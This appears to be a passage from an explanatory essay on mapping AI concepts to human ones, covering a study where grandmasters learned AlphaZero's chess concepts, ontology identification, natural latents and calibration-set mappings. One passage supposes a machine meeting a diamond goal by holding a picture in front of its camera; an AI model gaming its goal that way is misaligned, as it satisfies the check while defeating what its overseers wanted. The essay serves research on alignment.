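Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 dimensions and human games covered 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's play contains some patterns that human play doesn't. But this comparison describes people's games as AlphaZero represents them, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that never shows up in those games.

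Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts without any explanation of them. They solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

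Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, performance improved on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. It could later give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and a long-term advantage. Each part of the plan was familiar, but the combination went against the principles people normally follow.

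The study had no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, although players at this level already do that. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the filters kept only concepts that another AI system could learn quickly.

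Still, the grandmasters seem to have learned ideas that a mapping into their existing concepts would have lost. Teaching may therefore work better than translation for some AI concepts. But ordinary users are unlikely to study puzzles before each request, and some concepts may be too hard for anyone to learn. Conitzer imagines ants that have aligned humans with their interests. The humans help with bridges and defence, which the ants understand, but the arrangement stops the humans from doing science, which the ants have no concept of.

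### Finding a diamond in a machine's model of the world

Finding a human concept inside an AI system's model of the world is part of a problem that AI safety researchers call ontology identification. The technical tutorial *Ontology identification* describes the problem as giving a goal to an advanced system whose representation of the world is likely to change in unforeseen ways.

The standard example is a machine that should make as much diamond as possible. *Ontology identification* defines diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine's model contained a labelled list of atoms, a program could count the ones that fit this definition. But a system that learns to predict its camera's input could store its knowledge in almost any form, and there is no general rule for finding which part of that knowledge represents diamond.

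Calibration examples help because they show which activations occur when a diamond is present. But if every example is a photograph, they can't distinguish diamonds from pictures of diamonds, and a machine whose goal was defined by those examples could satisfy it by holding a picture in front of its camera.

Even a correct mapping may stop working when the AI system learns more. Suppose its model treats carbon atoms as basic objects, and it then discovers nuclear physics. "Carbon" now has to mean a nucleus with six protons. Somebody has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, also counts, a question that couldn't be expressed in the old model. For a concept such as "person", the equivalent decision would be a moral one.

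*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes transferring the goal by mapping the new model to the old one. Suppose a state in the new model corresponds to diamond in the old one with probability 0.9 and to graphite with probability 0.1. If diamond is worth 1 and graphite 0, the state is worth 0.9. The mapping depends only on the structure of the two models, not on their labels, so it could have the same problem as unsupervised alignment when two matchings fit equally well.

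In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove the conditions under which one agent's concept must have a translation in another's model. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two things they can observe, but may explain them with different concepts. Each agent's concepts must account for everything the two observations have in common. Alice can then be sure that Bob's concepts determine hers if and only if her concept can be worked out from either observation alone.

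Temperature meets this condition. If a gas has settled to an even temperature, you can work out that temperature from either of two distant parts. Once you know it, you can't learn anything more about one part from the details of the other. Any model that fully explains what the two parts have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form.

The condition is necessary because Bob might use one of the observations as his explanation. If Alice's concept could not be worked out from that observation, Bob's model would not determine her concept. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result also holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met.

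"Visually appealing to this user" may not meet the condition, because it may be impossible to tell from any single part of a poster whether the whole is appealing. The proof also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, which a beginner and AlphaZero don't. The proof shows only that a translation exists, not how to find it.

### Beyond the calibration set

A fitted mapping could still be useful for items like those in the calibration set. It could predict which of two posters a user would call "appealing", and show where the user differs from most people so that the system can check with the user in those cases.

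The mapping may fail on other items, as the vet from the earlier example shows. Dog and cat are 2 apart for Person A and 6 apart for the vet. If we use Person A's space as the shared space, a single rating of dog and cat gives the second dimension a weight of 9, because √(9 × 2²) = 6. But car and van differ on the same dimension, so the mapping also puts them 6 apart, although they are only 2 apart for the vet.

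A held-out test would reveal this mistake only if it included vehicles. Developers should therefore hold out whole categories, not just random pairs from the categories they used for fitting. Hyperalignment had the same problem when researchers fitted rotations to still pictures and tested them on a film.

For values, the gap between the calibration set and real use could be much larger. *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks where information about human values would come from if a narrow set of answers to factual questions were enough to find human concepts. One possible answer is assumptions about what the right mapping looks like. If so, those assumptions would determine what the mapping does in unfamiliar cases, and the user's answers would provide little protection against a wrong mapping.

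A calibration set can also reveal more than the user expects. Tang and Huth warn that people who only watched silent films for the alignment gave researchers enough data to decode language. Similarly, harmless-looking ratings might let a company predict a user's views on sensitive subjects, so users should know what a mapping can predict before they agree to it.

One safeguard for concepts that only the AI system has would be to measure how much of a pattern the mapping discards. The pattern (3, 1, 5) has a squared length of 35, and the part the mapping keeps has a squared length of 10, so the system could warn the user that "dog" captures only 29% of the pattern. A threshold based on this percentage would still miss small but important differences, such as the one between Person A's dog and cat.
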